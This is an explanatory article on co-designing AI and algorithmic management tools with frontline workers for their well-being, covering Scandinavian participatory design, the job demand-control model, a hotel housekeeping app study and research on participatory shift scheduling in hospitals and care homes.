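# Co-designing AI tools with frontline workers for well-being at work

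## What co-design is and what well-being at work means

In co-design, the people who will use a tool make design decisions together with its designers. The approach grew out of Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and other software that allocates, scores or records work. Much of that software affects frontline workers, who deal directly with patients, clients or the public, such as nurses, care aides, social workers and job-centre caseworkers. Hospitals use it to draw up rosters, job centres to estimate who will stay unemployed, and social services to turn recorded conversations into case notes. Employers mostly buy such tools to save time or money. Co-design for well-being aims instead to help workers stay healthy, keep control over what they do and feel that they are doing it well.

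### Taking part and having influence

Almost any organisation that introduces new software can claim to have involved its staff, but such claims tend to blur the difference between participation and influence. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), who ran one of the Scandinavian projects they review in *User Participation and Democracy*, say that users participate when they take part in the development work and have influence when they hold power over design decisions.

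Consultation lets staff comment on a finished plan, which managers may then carry out unchanged. In user testing, designers watch people try a product and note where they have trouble. A tester can show that a button is in the wrong place, but has no say in whether the product should rank clients at all. Both are useful, but neither is co-design. Participation in use, which is also distinct from co-design, means that workers influence a tool's outcome each time it runs, for example by entering the shifts they would like. A nurse can have a lot of this influence in a rostering program she had no part in designing, or she might help design a program that then runs without her input.

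Critics call involvement for show "participation washing". *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a record that links each contribution to a change in the system or in the rules around it, so that outsiders can tell whether participants had real influence. Few AI projects would do well by that standard. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, cite one review in which most participatory AI work only informed or consulted people, and another in which most participation came after developers had settled the core architecture.

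It also matters what the workers are free to change. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) describes participatory AI design as letting affected people shape a system's purposes, data, roles and controls. For tools at work it helps to distinguish five levels of influence:

- **The interface.** Housekeepers tap pictures of missing supplies so that they need not type.
- **The data.** Care aides get the half hour they spend calming an anxious client entered as work.
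- **The prediction target**, the outcome that a model forecasts. Caseworkers ask for a forecast of whether a client will keep a new job, where the designers had planned to forecast long-term unemployment.
- **The rules for use.** A contract lets workers override the order of tasks that the software recommends.
- **Whether anyone builds the tool at all.** Nurses turn down bedside cameras before the hospital orders them.

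When workers can influence only the interface, a tool can become more pleasant to use while still measuring the wrong thing. Bjerknes and Bratteteig distinguish four levels at which people exert influence, from the single work situation, through the workplace and relations between organisations, to working life as a whole. Staff on a hospital ward, for instance, can choose their own application, but they cannot write the labour law that entitles them to a say.

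### Where the idea comes from

Around 1960, the Norwegian trade union federation and the employers' federation began a joint programme on democracy in industry. The employers hoped for rationalisation, while the unions hoped to gain more power on the shop floor. One result was a revised work environment act of 1977, which requires employers to tell workers about systems for planning and performing work and emphasises training and participation in design.

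Some unions wanted a more openly political approach. From 1971 to 1973 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union ran a project on how its members should respond to computers. The project produced textbooks, courses and technology agreements with employers. The first agreement was at the company Viking Askim in 1973. Two more projects followed, DEMOS in Sweden (1975 to 1979) and DUE in Denmark (1977 to 1980). All three assumed a basic conflict of interest between workers and employers, and their researchers thought they had a duty to help the weaker side.

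A strong union could bargain over the computers on offer, but it could not create better ones. So in the UTOPIA project (1981 to 1984), researchers worked with the Nordic Graphical Union to design an alternative system for newspaper page make-up. Written system descriptions proved too abstract for the graphical workers, so the researchers switched to mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and laser printer and large drawings for the screen. The workers showed what they needed by acting out their work with these mock-ups. In *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by project members, Ehn says this low-tech prototyping greatly influenced later design practice. The vendor, however, ran short of capital before finishing a commercial version of the system. Workers also rarely share a single interest, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticize UTOPIA for supporting skilled graphical workers at the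 expense of women and unskilled men in the same composing rooms.

The Florence project (1984 to 1987) applied these ideas in Norwegian hospitals. Its researchers chose nursing because it is largely women's work, mixes manual tasks with expert knowledge, and depends on constant work with other professions. They worked in two wards. The project group included nurses, physicians and nursing assistants, and the nurses' professional federation had a seat on the steering committee. The researchers aimed to build a computer system for daily nursing based on the nurses' own professional language. This required what they called mutual learning, in which the designers learned how a ward runs and the nurses learned what a computer could do. The project produced two prototypes and a small pilot system, which one ward kept using after the project formally ended. The pilot system would have been more useful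 if it had connected to the hospital's other systems.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1988), in *The memoirs of two survivors*, recount the last evaluation meeting, at which the nurses found the system useful but could not fully explain why. Their judgment does not establish whether they were less tired or less strained, which co-design projects have often not examined.

Two of the usual reasons for letting workers decide are practical: designers build better systems when they understand the work, and people resist a change less when they know what to expect. The political reason is that members of an organisation have a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. Elmqvist and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University in Denmark, apply this democratic argument to AI. An employer who values participation only because it improves software can drop it once a designer does as well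 alone, but one who considers it a right has to respect it even when the workers choose a slower tool.

A formal right may achieve little. In 1992 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler claimed that the Scandinavian research had had little or no effect on society. Bjerknes and Bratteteig defend the research's ideas more than its results, and they concede that participatory design becomes "a pleasant experiment" for the participants if an organisation is unwilling to make the proposed changes.

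### The methods

*Co-Producing AI* (2025) lists workshops, role-play, scenario building and prototyping among current methods, and most projects combine several.

A workshop brings a group of workers together for an hour or two. The facilitator asks how the work goes now, what a tool has changed or might change, and what the workers would want instead. Afterwards the researchers sort the answers into themes. Workshops about AI take extra preparation, because people cannot sensibly choose among possibilities they have never heard of. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* warns that participants need resources for reasoning about AI as well as a chance to react to a proposal, and that the examples researchers bring will shape what participants come up with.

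Participatory prototyping starts with a specific complaint. A worker suggests a remedy, a designer turns it into a rough model on paper or screen, the worker tries it and points out problems, and the designer changes it. It helps if the model looks rough, because people are more reluctant to criticize something that looks finished.

Workers can also try a prototype on cases they have handled. They bring the records, with names removed, run the tool on them and compare its output with what they did at the time. Because they know how each case turned out and what the file left out, they will notice mistakes that a demonstration with invented data would hide. Hindsight may lead them to give the tool too little credit, since outcomes that were uncertain at the time look obvious afterwards.

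Speculation deals with systems that do not exist yet. Participants tell stories or draw scenes from an imagined workplace to decide what they would welcome or refuse before a vendor decides for them. Researchers have done this collectively with home care aides. Kang and Fox (2022), in *Stories from the Frontline*, report the criticism that asking people to imagine ideal conditions produces infeasible solutions, which frustrate the people who have least.

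In a long field trial, workers use the tool in their ordinary work for weeks or months while the designers keep changing it. Some problems only appear over that length of time. Kang and Fox heard about such problems during 20 months at an American airport that had taken on four floor-cleaning robots, although the cleaners there had not designed anything. The cleaners never quite knew where the robots were or how they were performing, and one complained that the robots added ten minutes to the routine. Researchers call this kind of extra work invisible work, meaning work that is needed but that nobody records, recognises or pays for.

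### Well-being, and why control matters to it

Well-being at work covers physical and mental health on the job, including rest, a manageable workload, control over one's work and a sense of dignity and purpose. Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Wellbeing*, take a similar definition from the labour economists Mutari and Figart. Its physical side includes fewer preventable injuries and the chance to rest, and its psychological side includes less stress and more say over hours, schedules and work processes. They also treat the power to make change as a necessary part of well-being. That is plausible, but if having a say counts as well-being by definition, every co-design project will count as a success, so evaluations need to measure health separately.

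The main reason to expect a link between the two is the job demand-control model, which the American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed in 1979. Demands are things like workload, time pressure and conflicting expectations. Job control is how far workers can decide what they do, when and how; Karasek's phrase, which *Job Characteristics, Well-Being and Physical Activity* quotes, was "the discretion permitted the worker in deciding how to meet these demands". Splitting each into high and low gives four kinds of job:

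| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low demands** | passive | low-strain |
| **High demands** | high-strain | active |

Two hypotheses follow, which *The Demand–Control Model and Pupils' Aggressive Behaviour towards Teachers* sets apart. The strain hypothesis puts the worst health in jobs with high demands and low control. In its simplest form demands D and control C each act separately on strain S:

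S = a + bD − cC

According to the buffer hypothesis, control also weakens the harm that demands do, which adds a term:

S = a + bD − cC − dDC

Each extra unit of demand now adds b − dC to strain, so a heavy day adds less strain for a worker who has more control. *A longitudinal perspective on the interplay of job demands and destructive leadership* describes the supposed mechanism, in which workers with control can organise how they do their work and put their energy into activities that release strain. For example, a nurse who can choose the order of her tasks can do a hard dressing change while she is fresh and sit down to paperwork afterwards.

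Software can move a job from "active" to "high-strain" without changing the number of tasks, by taking away workers' choice of the order in which they do them. Counting completed tasks would not reveal this change.

The evidence for the demand–control model is mixed. *The Demand–Control Model and Pupils' Aggressive Behaviour towards Teachers* cites a study in which teachers with high demands and low decision authority were significantly more emotionally exhausted. But *Comparison of alternative versions of the job demand-control scales*, which draws on 17 European cohort studies, notes that some studies link stressors at work to ill health and mortality, while others do not. Inconsistent measurement is part of the problem. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation* cites a review of 496 observational studies that varied widely in what they counted as high strain.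 Observational studies also cannot easily rule out that healthier people get the jobs with more freedom. The model is a good reason to expect that returning control to workers will help them, but the effect still needs to be checked.

Researchers measure well-being at work in several ways. Burnout scales ask how often people feel drained by their work or detached from the people they serve. *Is Job Control a Double-Edged Sword?* calls emotional exhaustion, a lack of energy, a core characteristic of burnout. The GHQ-12, a twelve-item version of the General Health Questionnaire, screens for mental distress with questions about concentration, worry, lost sleep and constant strain. One common method scores each answer from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 36, with higher totals indicating more distress. Researchers can track sleep with diaries or wrist-worn sensors. They can get sickness absence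 from payroll records, which are cheap to use and don't rely on workers' memories, though absence also falls when people go to work ill.

Time saved is on none of these scales. It lowers demands only if the worker gets to keep the time, and often she does not. Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* describes a housekeeper, Luz Nuñez, at a resort near Palm Springs that uses an app called HotSOS Housekeeping. A "do not disturb" sign used to leave Nuñez a few spare minutes for the next room. Now she logs the sign and another room appears in her queue. She also logs her legally required breaks and works through them, for fear of missing her daily quota. The app's vendor, Amadeus, advertises double-digit productivity gains and savings of $166 per room per year, and nothing in Nuñez's account contradicts that. (A colleague at the same resort finds the app handy.)

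It also matters which tasks a tool saves time on. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that tasks high in creativity, freedom and happiness are especially likely to be exposed to AI. A tool that takes over the tasks people enjoy may save them a lot of time but make their jobs worse.

### Hotel housekeepers and the room-assignment app

Hotel housekeeping resembles care work in that it is physically heavy, is done mostly by women and involves constant small dealings with the public. Between 2020 and 2022, Spektor and colleagues worked with a hospitality union to study 75 unionised American housekeepers, all women, who used an app given the pseudonym UpKeep. Their study is an unusually complete example of how complaints become design requirements. UpKeep assigns rooms and relays messages between departments. It is a form of algorithmic management, which means software that assigns,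 schedules, tracks or evaluates work. Before the app was introduced, housekeepers worked from a paper list and cleaned the rooms in whatever order they liked.

Sixty-nine housekeepers came to three 90-minute workshops. They talked about their work before and after the app, about technology they would like instead, and about what made them proud of the job. Interviews followed, and then five women who knew the app particularly well each had two one-hour sessions over ten weeks. In the first session they described their workarounds and suggested features, which the researchers drew up as mock-up screens. In the second they went through everyone's mock-ups and considered how each would affect colleagues, guests and managers. The union had recruited the participants, and many were stewards or organisers. Spektor and colleagues warn that housekeepers who struggle with the app may have quite different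 needs.

The researchers sorted the results under three headings, one of which was self-efficacy, meaning the capacity to make one's own decisions at work, including the order and timing of tasks. Housekeepers complained that the app sent them to distant rooms when there was one to clean nearby, and every participant wanted to choose the order of her own list. They also complained of being blamed for unfinished rooms when the hotel had run out of linen. The app therefore needed to let them record that a room could not be completed, and why, by tapping pictures of the missing items. It could then pass the request on, and the housekeeper would have a record for any grievance hearing. Guests who had declined service still asked for towels, so the women also wanted a status that showed when they were busy with unassigned work.

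The housekeepers' main complaint about transparency, meaning how much workers know about the reasons for decisions, was the rush room. A supervisor used to phone or walk over to explain that someone was off sick, but with the app, extra rooms appeared on the list without explanation. The housekeepers asked for a short note with the reason and a thank-you, and for a bulletin board with the day's events. They also wanted to see whether anyone had read their messages to supervisors, which could go unanswered for an hour or two.

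Workers complained that the app ignored differences in how much work each assignment took. A room takes far more cleaning after checkout than during a guest's stay, and even more if it has gone four days without service. Moving between floors means pushing a cart that weighs around 400 pounds. The mock-ups therefore showed each room's type, the days since its last cleaning and the travel time to it. One mock-up also greyed out the "assign room" button if a supervisor tried to assign more checkout rooms than the union contract allowed.

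Several of these wishes conflicted. In the first sessions, some women had suggested a button for refusing a room. When they saw it drawn, they realised they would fear for their jobs if they pressed it. The researchers add that rooms refused by senior staff could fall to junior colleagues, so one person's self-efficacy could increase another's workload. One woman hesitated even to report missing linen, because somebody else would then have to "run around like crazy" to fetch it.

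Transparency also conflicted with self-efficacy. A full record of uncredited work would strengthen the union's case for lighter quotas, but a manager could also use it to see when a housekeeper had been standing still. Transparency took effort too, because someone has to enter or read the status updates and linked messages on a phone between cleaning bathrooms. Software could fill in some of this automatically, but only with more sensors in the building. The refusal button is the most instructive of these conflicts because it would have been easy to program but useless without a change in who has the power to dismiss workers.

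### What became of the ideas

Neither the original study nor its follow-up reports that the vendor built any of these design ideas in response. But workers at a number of hotels did gain the one that every participant wanted, choosing the order of rooms, through collective bargaining.

In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union, the local branch of the national union UNITE HERE, began raising the HotSOS app with the big casino employers in 2019. (UpKeep is a pseudonym, so people outside the study can't tell whether it is the same product.) Housekeepers described their workdays to management at about a dozen meetings. According to Proof News, agreements in late 2022 let them choose the order of their assigned rooms and mostly kept them near their usual stations. Aramayo (2025), in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, told a US Senate committee that the union had also asked more than a hundred housekeepers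 elsewhere to record their assignments. The software had made one of them alternate between two floors four times over 11 rooms. He reported agreements under which such programs recommend an order but do not dictate it. Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, likewise credits data that Las Vegas housekeepers gathered themselves.

These accounts come largely from the union, which has a strong interest in crediting bargaining. Still, the dates fit, and the union had a contractual right to negotiate over new technology. It won that right after a 2018 strike at Marriott, in contract language that also requires the employer to announce new technology in advance, by 165 days according to Fortune. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* counts over one hundred such negotiations since then. Of the levels of influence, the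 design sessions dealt mostly with the interface and the data, while the contracts changed the rules for use.

Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Working Together*, studied a hotel where the union contract already guaranteed housekeepers what the earlier participants had asked for, the right to choose the order of their rooms. They spent three days there in May 2023 and interviewed 60 people, 37 of them housekeepers. The two papers disagree about whether the software supports self-sequencing. In the 2023 study it was an existing feature that most hotels had left switched off, whereas the 2025 study found no direct support for it. This hotel worked around the problem by giving every room the same priority, and a housekeeper could press "come back later" until the room she wanted came up. In other hotels, without the contract, she would have had to follow the list.

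Experienced housekeepers used this freedom to plan their routes and to time the difficult rooms. The researchers did not measure strain or health, so we don't know how much it helped. Other problems remained. Supervisors insisted that the women log each room as they finished it, though logging several at a time would have been quicker. At least 12 housekeepers and housemen (the men who fetch linen and supplies) preferred to make requests by voice, and some had trouble with English menus. One woman's phone regularly ran out of battery, so she spent her lunch break charging it and recorded her rooms on paper.

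The app also strained relations between colleagues. A housekeeper whom the researchers call Yuki wanted a houseman to take away a microwave that a guest had borrowed. She asked him in the cafeteria, without success. Her remaining option was to file a ticket against a man she worked with every day, and the system would alert his supervisor if he did not respond. No menu item covered microwaves, so she would have had to type out the request. "So what, did I have to make a UpKeep for that?" she asked.

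## Hospital staff and shift-scheduling software

Hospitals and care homes never close, so for their staff, control over work includes which days and nights they work as well as how they order their tasks during a shift. In *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work*, Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021) cite evidence that shift work disturbs sleep, health and social life, and that some control over the schedule partly offsets the harm. Rosters are also slow to draw up by hand, which makes them a target for automation.

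### Rostering as an optimisation problem

A rostering program treats every pairing of a nurse with a shift as a yes-or-no decision. The variable x(i,s) is 1 if nurse i works shift s, and 0 otherwise. A three-week roster for a ward with 20 nurses and three shifts a day involves 1,260 of these decisions, and the program searches for the best combination.

Hard constraints rule out some combinations. The law sets a minimum rest between shifts and a maximum number of hours, and each shift may need at least one registered nurse. For example, if shifts s and t are too close together, the program requires x(i,s) + x(i,t) ≤ 1 for every nurse i, so nobody works both.

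Preferences are softer. The program may refuse a request for a free Saturday, but each refusal makes the roster count as slightly worse. How much worse depends on the objective, the single number that the program tries to make as small as possible. A simple one is:

objective = wage cost + P × (unfilled places) + q × (refused requests)

Whoever sets P and q decides how much staff requests count. If P is very large and q very small, the program fills the shifts as cheaply as it can and uses requests only to break ties. Uhde and colleagues report that existing systems mostly aim for efficiency. Some include fairness rules, but workers usually still only submit preferences and have no say in whose are granted.

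Shift schedules can often be improved without breaking any rule. In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) point out that legal and economic constraints leave a set of workable schedules, which differ in how they affect each person. The software could choose among them based on staff well-being if it could measure it.

### Putting well-being into the objective

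For *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine shift workers and two scheduling managers about what makes a schedule good or bad, and turned the answers into a list of features. Another 25 shift workers then used a web tool to build models of their own preferences, while a researcher watched over video and asked about their reasoning.

Each worker began by answering nine questions about each task in her job, including how stressful it was, whether it put her health at risk and how much she could decide for herself. She then ranked the tasks from best to worst.

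For schedules, the tool offered six features: the type of shift (its day, starting time and length), total weekly hours, working on weekdays only, working on both weekdays and weekends, having the same days each week, and having the same number of days each week. The worker rated the importance of each feature as none, low, medium or high, according to *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being*, a working-paper version of the study by Lee, Nigam and colleagues. The tool dropped any feature rated as having no importance and used the rest to generate pairs of imaginary schedules. Workers chose the schedule they preferred from each pair, and did this 28 times on average.

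The tool then looked for weights that would explain her choices. It assumed that a schedule's value to her, U, is a weighted sum of its features:

U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is 1 if the schedule has the feature and 0 if it does not. The probability that she picks schedule A over schedule B depends on the gap between their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

The predicted probability that the worker chooses schedule A is 50% when the two schedules are equally good and about 88% when A is better by 2 points. This is logistic regression, which allows for people not always choosing consistently. At the end, the worker saw the learned weights next to her own ratings, along with five schedules the model had ranked, and chose whether the weights or the ratings described her better.

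A second model dealt with fairness between colleagues. The worker was shown imaginary people, such as someone very reliable and someone who had received fewer hours than she asked for, and said which of them should get a shift. This took 34 comparisons on average.

The schedule models differed greatly from person to person, and almost every feature was the most important one for somebody. Students often wanted weekends, people caring for children wanted weekdays, and some workers would accept fewer hours to get the times they liked. Workers agreed more about fairness. Most put reliability and performance first, then need, and gave little weight to seniority.

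Lee and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted choices outside their training data. The fairness models were right 84.04% of the time, but the schedule models were right only 55.64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A program using the schedule models would often give people schedules they would not have chosen. The weighted sum may be too simple, since someone might want long hours only on weekdays, and Lee and colleagues suggest trying non-linear models. Even so, 15 of the 25 workers preferred the learned schedule weights to their own ratings. They paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figure, so their approval is weak evidence that the models work.

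The exercise may have helped the workers more than the models did. One woman first said that total hours mattered most to her. After the comparisons, she agreed that total hours ranked second to last and working only on weekdays ranked first, and she planned to tell her manager. Another worker complained that his manager kept scheduling him on days he had said he was unavailable.

None of these models was used to schedule a real shift. Eleven of the 25 workers were in fast food and only two in healthcare, and nobody measured their health. The models are called well-being models, but they record what people want, which is not always what is good for them. Workers found their favourite tasks less stressful than their least favourite ones, but the two did not differ in perceived risk to physical health.

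### An example with three nurses

Suppose that a hospital did have a reliable score for each nurse's well-being. It would still have to decide how to combine the scores. In this example all the numbers are invented. Asha, Beth and Carla have to cover a Tuesday night and a Saturday night. Each night needs one nurse, and nobody may work both. The scores, out of 10, are:

| | No night | Tuesday night | Saturday night |
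|---|---|---|---|
| **Asha** | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| **Beth** | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| **Carla** | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Carla's scores are low because she has just finished a run of nights and is already tired. There are six possible rosters:

| Tuesday | Saturday | Free | Total well-being | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Carla | Beth | 8 + 3 + 9 = **20** | 3 |
| Asha | Beth | Carla | 8 + 5 + 6 = 19 | **5** |
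| Beth | Carla | Asha | 6 + 3 + 9 = 18 | 3 |
| Carla | Beth | Asha | 4 + 5 + 9 = 18 | 4 |
| Carla | Asha | Beth | 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 | 4 |
| Beth | Asha | Carla | 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 | 4 |

A program that maximises total well-being assigns the Saturday shift to Carla, because it would lower her score by three points and Beth's by four. Carla is the most tired nurse, so her score has less room to fall. A program that protects the worst-off nurse assigns the shift to Beth instead, which reduces the total by one point but raises the lowest score from 3 to 5.

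Both calculations assume that a point means the same for each nurse, but the models of Lee and colleagues do not guarantee this, because they estimate each person's weights from her own choices alone. Someone who chooses erratically will tend to get small weights, so her wishes would count for less in a total. If the schedule instead protects the worst-off nurse, anyone who scores every shift low will get first pick, and staff would probably notice this fairly soon.

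The three managers in the study, all from fast food, leaned towards satisfying everyone equally over maximising total satisfaction, but they disagreed on what to equalise. One thought nobody should get their preferred tasks more than twice a month, another wanted to respect people's availability as far as possible, and the third wanted to share out hours evenly. All three liked the idea of taking turns. One also suggested drawing up several schedules and asking the staff, which would be closer to co-design than any of the formulas.

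### What care workers consider fair

Uhde and colleagues asked care workers directly about fairness, first interviewing three nurses at a retirement home. All three thought that, in general, everybody should get the same, and one called it a "no-go" for a colleague to have one free weekend when another had three. But they judged particular conflicts by need. For example, a doctor's appointment should come before a visit to the hairdresser.

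An experiment with 51 care workers, nearly all in Germany, tested whether others felt the same way. Each read 18 short scenarios in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off, then rated the fairness of the decision about who got it from 1 to 7. Decisions based on need, such as a doctor's appointment or a friend's wedding, averaged 5.06. Those based on equal shares, which favored someone who had been granted few recent requests, averaged 4.57. Those based on merit, such as always standing in for sick colleagues, averaged 4.11.

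If designers ask staff what a fair roster is, most will talk about equal treatment, but software built on that answer will handle actual conflicts in a way the same people find less fair. It helps to work through real cases with staff.

The German results also differ from those of Lee and colleagues, whose participants put merit first. For hourly fast-food workers, a shift is income, whereas the German care workers were competing for time off. A fairness rule that suits one workplace may therefore be wrong for another.

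Need is hard to build into scheduling software. To compare a parent's childcare problem with a colleague's concert ticket, the software would have to know whether the parent has a partner at home and how much the concert matters. Two of the interviewed nurses did not want to explain their reasons to others. Judging by need can also hurt people whose needs are less visible. A young nurse had heard that she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations, and said it made her feel like a robot.

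Uhde and colleagues therefore suggest that software should point out conflicts and let the people involved decide. Participants who read about joint decisions rated them 4.84 on average, while those who read about decisions by the system rated them 4.33. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the reported test statistic would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

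### A self-scheduling app in a retirement community

Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl then built such software with a German retirement community that had about 45 care workers and 120 residents. Staff there wrote requests for days off in a paper notebook. The leaders of five small teams drafted the monthly schedules, and a central planner checked them. At the outset, the care workers hoped for more control, while the planner and team leaders hoped to save time.

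The design work began in May 2017 with interviews about what people enjoyed in the existing process. Four of the five interviewees had planning experience, and two of those four also worked as nurses. The fifth, a care worker, had little to say because he had only ever submitted requests. The researchers used the answers to design a new process and showed it as a video in two workshops, one with team leaders and one with care workers. They also interviewed three more care workers, who found the recorded applause for colleagues who stood in for others slightly excessive.

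The resulting app ran on a tablet in one team's area. Workers could ask for a free morning, afternoon or whole day up to three times a month, and mark one wish as a priority. If too many people wanted the same shift off, the app alerted only those involved, who could withdraw a wish or talk to each other. By design, the app had no space for giving reasons.

After two monthly rounds, ten care workers discussed the app in a focus group. They said that all their wishes were important, so the researchers removed the priority button and raised the limit to five wishes a month. The staff could not change other parts of the scheduling. The central planner could still alter the schedule for legal reasons, and because of management decisions and economic pressure, the team got its schedule about two weeks ahead instead of the several weeks the designers had wanted.

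Uhde and colleagues followed the team for nine months in 2019. Eleven workers entered 105 wishes, and five people never used the app. The most active user entered 26, more than ten of her colleagues combined. Nobody used the feature for resolving conflicts.

The interviews help explain this. One woman saw her partner only every second weekend, yet would not ask for time off to go to a Christmas market with him. She thought her colleagues would not mind, but said "I think I'm too proud for that". Another admired a colleague who planned months ahead, but could not do it herself: "I don't even know what I should eat next week". Some staff also kept using the paper notebook because they could write down why a day mattered.

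An optimiser would schedule a worker who submitted no wish as if she did not mind when she worked. In this team, she might also have been proud, disorganised or reluctant to be a nuisance. The roster would then suit the colleagues who ask most. Uhde and colleagues found that staff had their own ways of avoiding conflicts, and recommend that software support these instead of making staff compete for free time.

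The trial of the app was small, management had picked the team for its good atmosphere, and the old notebook stayed in use alongside the app throughout. The researchers designed the app for well-being and asked people about their experiences, but they did not measure sleep, strain or absence. That kind of evidence comes only from studies of software that staff did not help to design.

### The Finnish studies

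Many Finnish hospitals use a program called Titania, which has an optional mode for participatory scheduling. Each ward agrees on rules, such as how many night and weekend shifts everyone must do. For each three-week period, staff enter the shifts they want and can see who else will be working. They negotiate changes, and the head nurse approves the result. On a ward that uses this mode, staff are required to take part.

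Staff participate here by using the software, though the ward's rules also give them some collective influence. Neither of the two Finnish studies describes staff as having designed the software. The studies therefore test whether control over shifts helps people, not whether co-design does.

Shiri, Karhula and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being*, surveyed hospital staff twice, two years apart. Of the 2,427 people at the start, 881 used the software and 1,546 had a head nurse draw up their rosters in the traditional way. Hospitals had chosen which wards would use the software, so the two groups differed. Users were younger on average, better educated and more likely to work nights.

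To make the comparison fairer, the researchers estimated how likely each person was to be a user, given her age, education, health, type of shifts and many other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the non-users who most resembled users. The results are risk ratios. A ratio of 0.70 means the risk among users was 70% of the risk among non-users. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

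| Outcome after two years | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low control over shifts | 0.34 | 0.25–0.46 |
| Short sleep (six hours or less) | 0.70 | 0.52–0.95 |
| Poor workability (6 or less on a scale of 0 to 10) | 0.74 | 0.55–0.99 |
| Psychological distress | 0.83 | 0.66–1.05 |
| Poor self-rated health | 0.88 | 0.51–1.52 |
| Work-life conflict | 1.03 | 0.87–1.23 |

Workability means how well people feel able to do their job. The large effect on control is unsurprising, since the software exists to give people control. Before any weighting, 11% of users and 14% of non-users slept six hours or less. This difference is modest but more interesting than the effect on control, because short sleep is a health outcome. People who can choose shifts to suit their own rhythm might well sleep longer.

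There was no clear change in distress, self-rated health or work-life conflict. This is somewhat disappointing for the job demand-control model, because distress did not clearly fall even though far fewer people lacked control. There could still have been a benefit, since the interval for distress ranges from a reduction of about a third to a slight increase, and so few people rated their health as poor that the estimate for health is very imprecise.

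The weighting left some differences between the groups. Even after weighting, 16% of users and 21% of non-users reported low control over their shifts at the start, so some of the apparent effect on control was already there. By the paper's counts, all 402 people excluded from the analysis because of missing answers were non-users. If they were doing better or worse than the non-users who remained, the comparison is biased. Shiri and colleagues say randomised trials are needed to confirm the findings.

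A year later, much of the same team used payroll records to follow 16,488 hospital employees from 2015 to 2019 in *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022). Of these employees, 6,143 started using participatory scheduling in 2017, 2018 or 2019, and the rest never did.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in the two groups:

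effect = (change among users) − (change among non-users)

For example, if short absences rose by 0.5 days among users and by 0.3 days among everyone else, the estimated effect would be 0.2 days. This calculation removes permanent differences between people, such as whether someone is a morning person. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the software. The researchers found some support for this assumption: before the software arrived, absence trends did not differ between the groups, though there were small differences in working-hour trends.

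Users then worked longer and less convenient hours. The share of weeks with more than 48 hours of work, initially 6.5%, rose by 0.6 percentage points in the first full year and 0.8 in the third. Weekend work rose from about 42%, by 1.8 points in the first year and 4.0 in the third. Single days off and shifts of more than 12 hours also became slightly more common.

Sickness absences of one to three days rose later. They had totaled about 3.6 days a year per person, and users took an extra 0.2 days in the second year and 0.8 (22%) in the third. But the third-year figure comes only from the 1,847 people who had started in 2017. Averaged over everyone and the whole period, the increase was 0.2 days, or 6%, and Turunen and colleagues call the effects on absence negligible.

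Some staff also used a schedule-evaluation tool, which checks a proposed roster for long hours, runs of night shifts and too little recovery time. Among those who changed their shifts on its advice, short absences rose by 0.5 days in the third year, compared with 0.8 among all users of participatory scheduling, and weekend work no longer rose clearly by then. The tool made no visible difference to weeks of more than 48 hours, which had increased by 0.9 points in the third year. Using the tool was voluntary, and people who check their rosters may also look after their health in other ways.

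Participatory scheduling may not cause more absence. An earlier study by the same team found less absence on wards that used the software. The 2022 study included only people who stayed in hospital shift work for five years, while ward averages also change when staff come and go. The 2022 study also cannot show that longer hours made people ill, partly because its estimates of absence already adjust for working hours. Short absences may reflect motivation as much as illness.

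The longer hours and the better sleep are compatible. Collective agreements did not allow planned overtime, and hours had to balance out over three weeks, so a nurse who worked a long week got more time off afterwards. Many people evidently like that arrangement. It could let them sleep well most nights but still wear them out over several years, which a two-year survey would have missed.

### How the process is run

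Participatory scheduling is also common in Sweden, where Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren (2026), in *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling*, examined whether it matters how a ward implements it. They surveyed 248 nurses, assistant nurses and care assistants on 12 units in two hospitals, and obtained the recorded working hours of 238 of them for the previous 90 days. All participants already used participatory scheduling.

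Staff typically propose their shifts over a period of one to ten weeks, and on some wards they can veto a few. They or a staffing assistant then fill the gaps, and a manager approves the schedule. From the survey answers the researchers identified six ways in which this process varied:

- how much support and personal influence staff had
- how much weight they gave to personal reasons such as errands and commuting
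- how easy the software was to use
- how far colleagues treated scheduling as a joint effort
- whether people liked to bunch their shifts together to get longer breaks
- whether the software or the manager warned them about bad schedules

Support and personal influence, such as having a manager who tried to meet their wishes and was willing to discuss their hours, made the most difference to how people felt. After adjustment for staffing, pace of work and personal circumstances, each step up on the scale of support and influence was associated with roughly double the odds of being content with one's hours, and of not often thinking about leaving. The software's ease of use had no detectable link with satisfaction, so a vendor that improves only the screens may not make staff more satisfied.

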